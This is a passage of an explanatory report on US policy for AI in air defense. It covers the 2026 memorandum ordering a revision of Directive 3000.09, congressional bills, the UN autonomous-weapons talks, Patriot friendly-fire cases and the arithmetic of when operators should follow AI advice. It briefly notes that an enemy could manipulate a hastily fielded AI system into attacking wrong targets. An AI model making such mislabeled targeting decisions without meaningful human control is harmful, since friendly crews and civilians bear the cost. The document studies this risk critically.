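On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the title used by the Secretary of Defense since 2025) 90 days to finish the revision and required annual reviews after that. It also directed national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

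The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is a weak standard for air defense unless the new directive adds a time requirement. An operator who has nine seconds to use a working abort switch can monitor the system and take corrective action, but may have no way to find out whether the action is needed.

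The memorandum does not specify what the update should require of weapon operators. It separately orders an AI curriculum for national security personnel that covers the capabilities and limitations of current systems. A general course like this could explain why AI makes mistakes, but a Patriot crew would still need to learn where its own software makes them.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire. He asked about mistaken recommendations from AI decision aids as well as mistakes by weapons, and warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into attacking the wrong target. Air defense is exposed to this danger because an attacker can study which flight paths and signals make the software label something friendly or hostile.

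The deadline was September 3. As of early December 2026, no revised directive seems to be public. The Pentagon may have written one without releasing it, but the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can check for rules on operators.

The Pentagon is reorganizing its work on drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that set a December 4 deadline for giving the services direction on robotics career fields. Such careers could let people stay with the same kind of system long enough to become expert, which Hawley found Patriot soldiers often could not do. But the plan concerns drones and does not change the careers of air-defense crews.

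Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but that the bill does not define human judgment. For air defense, the reporting rule could be more useful than the human judgment requirement, because researchers still cannot tell how often Patriot mislabeled aircraft in 2003. The reports would help most if they included mistakes that crews caught before firing.

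Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that a congressional watchdog surveyed military AI projects, including software for recognizing targets, and found that they do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

### Air defense in the UN debate

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Many states and campaign groups want new rules or a ban, largely for ethical reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Air defenses complicate the discussion because some already select and engage targets by themselves.

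People who think supervised autonomy is manageable can point out that militaries have used such systems for decades, mainly against missiles, and that nobody can approve every shot during a large attack. The American exemption reflects similar reasoning. Bode and Watts cite the same systems as evidence that human control has already become weak, and worry that states will come to accept a nominal veto as sufficient.

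The record does not settle the argument, partly because the two sides can calculate the error rate differently. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which is an alarming share of its engagements but a tiny share of friendly flights. Long service is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because many systems have gone most of their time in service without firing at anything.

The accidents show that simple rules would miss much of the problem. A treaty that required human approval for every shot would have allowed the Gettysburg to fire, because its captain made the decision. A treaty that limited supervised weapons to attacking objects, not people, would have allowed the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. In both cases the critical mistake came earlier, when the crew or the software misidentified the aircraft.

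A group of government experts set up in 2016 was still discussing a draft text in 2025. In 2023 the United Nations called for a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Just Security, countries had not reached that goal as of July 2026, partly because they disagreed about how to define such weapons. A definition like the Pentagon's would cover Patriot in automatic mode. The drafters would then have to decide whether to exempt air defenses, and whether an exemption should depend on what operators can do in the time they have.

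### AI in air-defense command

The Army's new air-defense command system, the Integrated Battle Command System, connects radars and launchers that used to work in separate batteries. The Army plans to define the functions that the system's operators perform and write algorithms for those functions.

This resembles the Navy's approach in the 1950s, when shipboard computers took over whatever tasks programmers could write strict rules for. Jordan's objection to the Fitts list also applies, because the operator would keep only the tasks nobody managed to describe. In air defense, one such task is noticing that a track looks odd. An analyst who watches crews handle ordinary traffic might never see anyone do this, so the task could disappear from the job without anyone deciding to remove it.

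A wider network could help with that task if it gives the crew information from a different kind of sensor, but it could also spread a mistake faster. In 2003, two Patriot batteries separately labeled the same F/A-18 a missile, and operators took the agreement as confirmation. If a network merges its data into a single track, a crew may not be able to tell whether the label is based on data from five radars or just one.

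Golden Dome, the program to defend the United States against missiles, would also use AI in fire control, which includes choosing an interceptor for each target and deciding when to launch. Computers have long been good at this. In 1960, the Navy's Cornfield system matched interceptors to targets without human help, but the targets in that experiment were already known to be hostile. Evidence that AI assigns interceptors well would likewise show little about whether it can identify targets.

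It is also unclear whether Directive 3000.09 covers some of this software. The 2023 version excludes systems that are "not weapon systems". Software built into Patriot that ranks targets is clearly covered, but a separate program that only advises a commander might not be, even if the commander nearly always follows its advice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by classifying the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Air-defense history supports the proposal, since both Patriot shootdowns began with a mislabeled aircraft, not a missile fault.

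### How officers use AI advice

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which trained air-defense crews use an AI aid are hard to find. The closest is the aircraft-identification test by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, in which military cadets were less likely than civilians to change their answers after receiving advice.

A simple calculation shows why neither group's rate of switching is right or wrong in itself. It starts from their accuracy in practice trials, which was 77% for the cadets and 52% for the civilians. Suppose an algorithm is correct 70% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. With only two possible answers, the chance that the algorithm is right when it disagrees with a person is

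(algorithm right × person wrong) ÷ (algorithm right × person wrong + algorithm wrong × person right).

For a typical cadet this is (0.70 × 0.23) ÷ (0.70 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.77), or 41%, so the cadet should usually keep the original answer. For a typical civilian it is 68%, so the civilian should usually switch. If the algorithm were correct 90% of the time, both should switch.

To use advice well, an officer therefore has to know how accurate the algorithm is, and how accurate their own judgment is, on the kind of track they are assessing. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only half the time about damaged aircraft. Participants in the cadet experiment were told how thoroughly developers had tested the algorithm, but the experiment does not show whether officers can learn which kinds of track an algorithm tends to get wrong.

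### Which older findings apply to learned systems?

Patriot's identification software used criteria that people had written, whereas a learned system derives its criteria from examples, such as thousands of recorded tracks with known identities. Some of the older findings should apply to both because they depend on people or arithmetic, not on how the software works.

The effect of base rates is the clearest case, since most missile alerts can be false even when the classifier is very accurate, whether or not it uses AI. People will still find it hard to watch for rare mistakes while doing other work, and operators who monitor a system but rarely make decisions will still lose practice.

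The finding that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information probably applies to learned systems too, although the experiments behind it used simpler aids. But it may be harder to act on. Designers of an older system could show the speed, altitude and IFF reply behind a label, whereas a learned system may combine hundreds of measurements in a way that no short list describes accurately. A neat on-screen explanation could therefore be convincing without being the real reason for the label.

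Of the older advice, the recommendations on training fit AI decision aids least well. Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to find out where Patriot's software fails and teach crews to recognize those situations. Investigators could find some of these failures by reading Patriot's written criteria. The British board, for example, saw that the definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad and recommended narrowing it. A learned classifier has no such definition to read, so testers have to find its errors by trial.

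Testers need many trials to detect rare errors. If a classifier mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, testers who try 30,000 flights still have about a 5% chance of seeing no errors. At that error rate, a war with as many friendly flights as the 2003 Iraq war would produce about four false missile labels.

A system can also do well on an overall test despite a serious weakness with unusual aircraft, such as Track 214, the imagined fighter with a broken transponder. If only 1% of the 30,000 test flights resemble Track 214, that is 300 flights. Even if the testers see no errors among them, the true error rate for such aircraft could be as high as 1 in 100. Testers can also only include the unusual groups they have thought of.

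The 2023 directive requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon using new data. Quick reprogramming would help correct the kind of error that persisted in Patriot for years, but retraining a learned system to fix one error can create others. As a result, a crew may have practiced on mistakes that the software no longer makes. The directive requires new tests after a change, but only a periodic review of training. In Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, people were slow to adjust when an aid's reliability changed, which suggests that crews should practice with each major update before they rely on it.

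A crew can check a label against an independent source without knowing why the software might be wrong. If a camera shows a cockpit, that is equally good evidence against a "missile" label whether the label came from a written rule or a learned one. Independent evidence therefore becomes more valuable as the software's errors become harder to predict, provided designers do not feed the camera's picture into the same model and show the crew only the combined answer.
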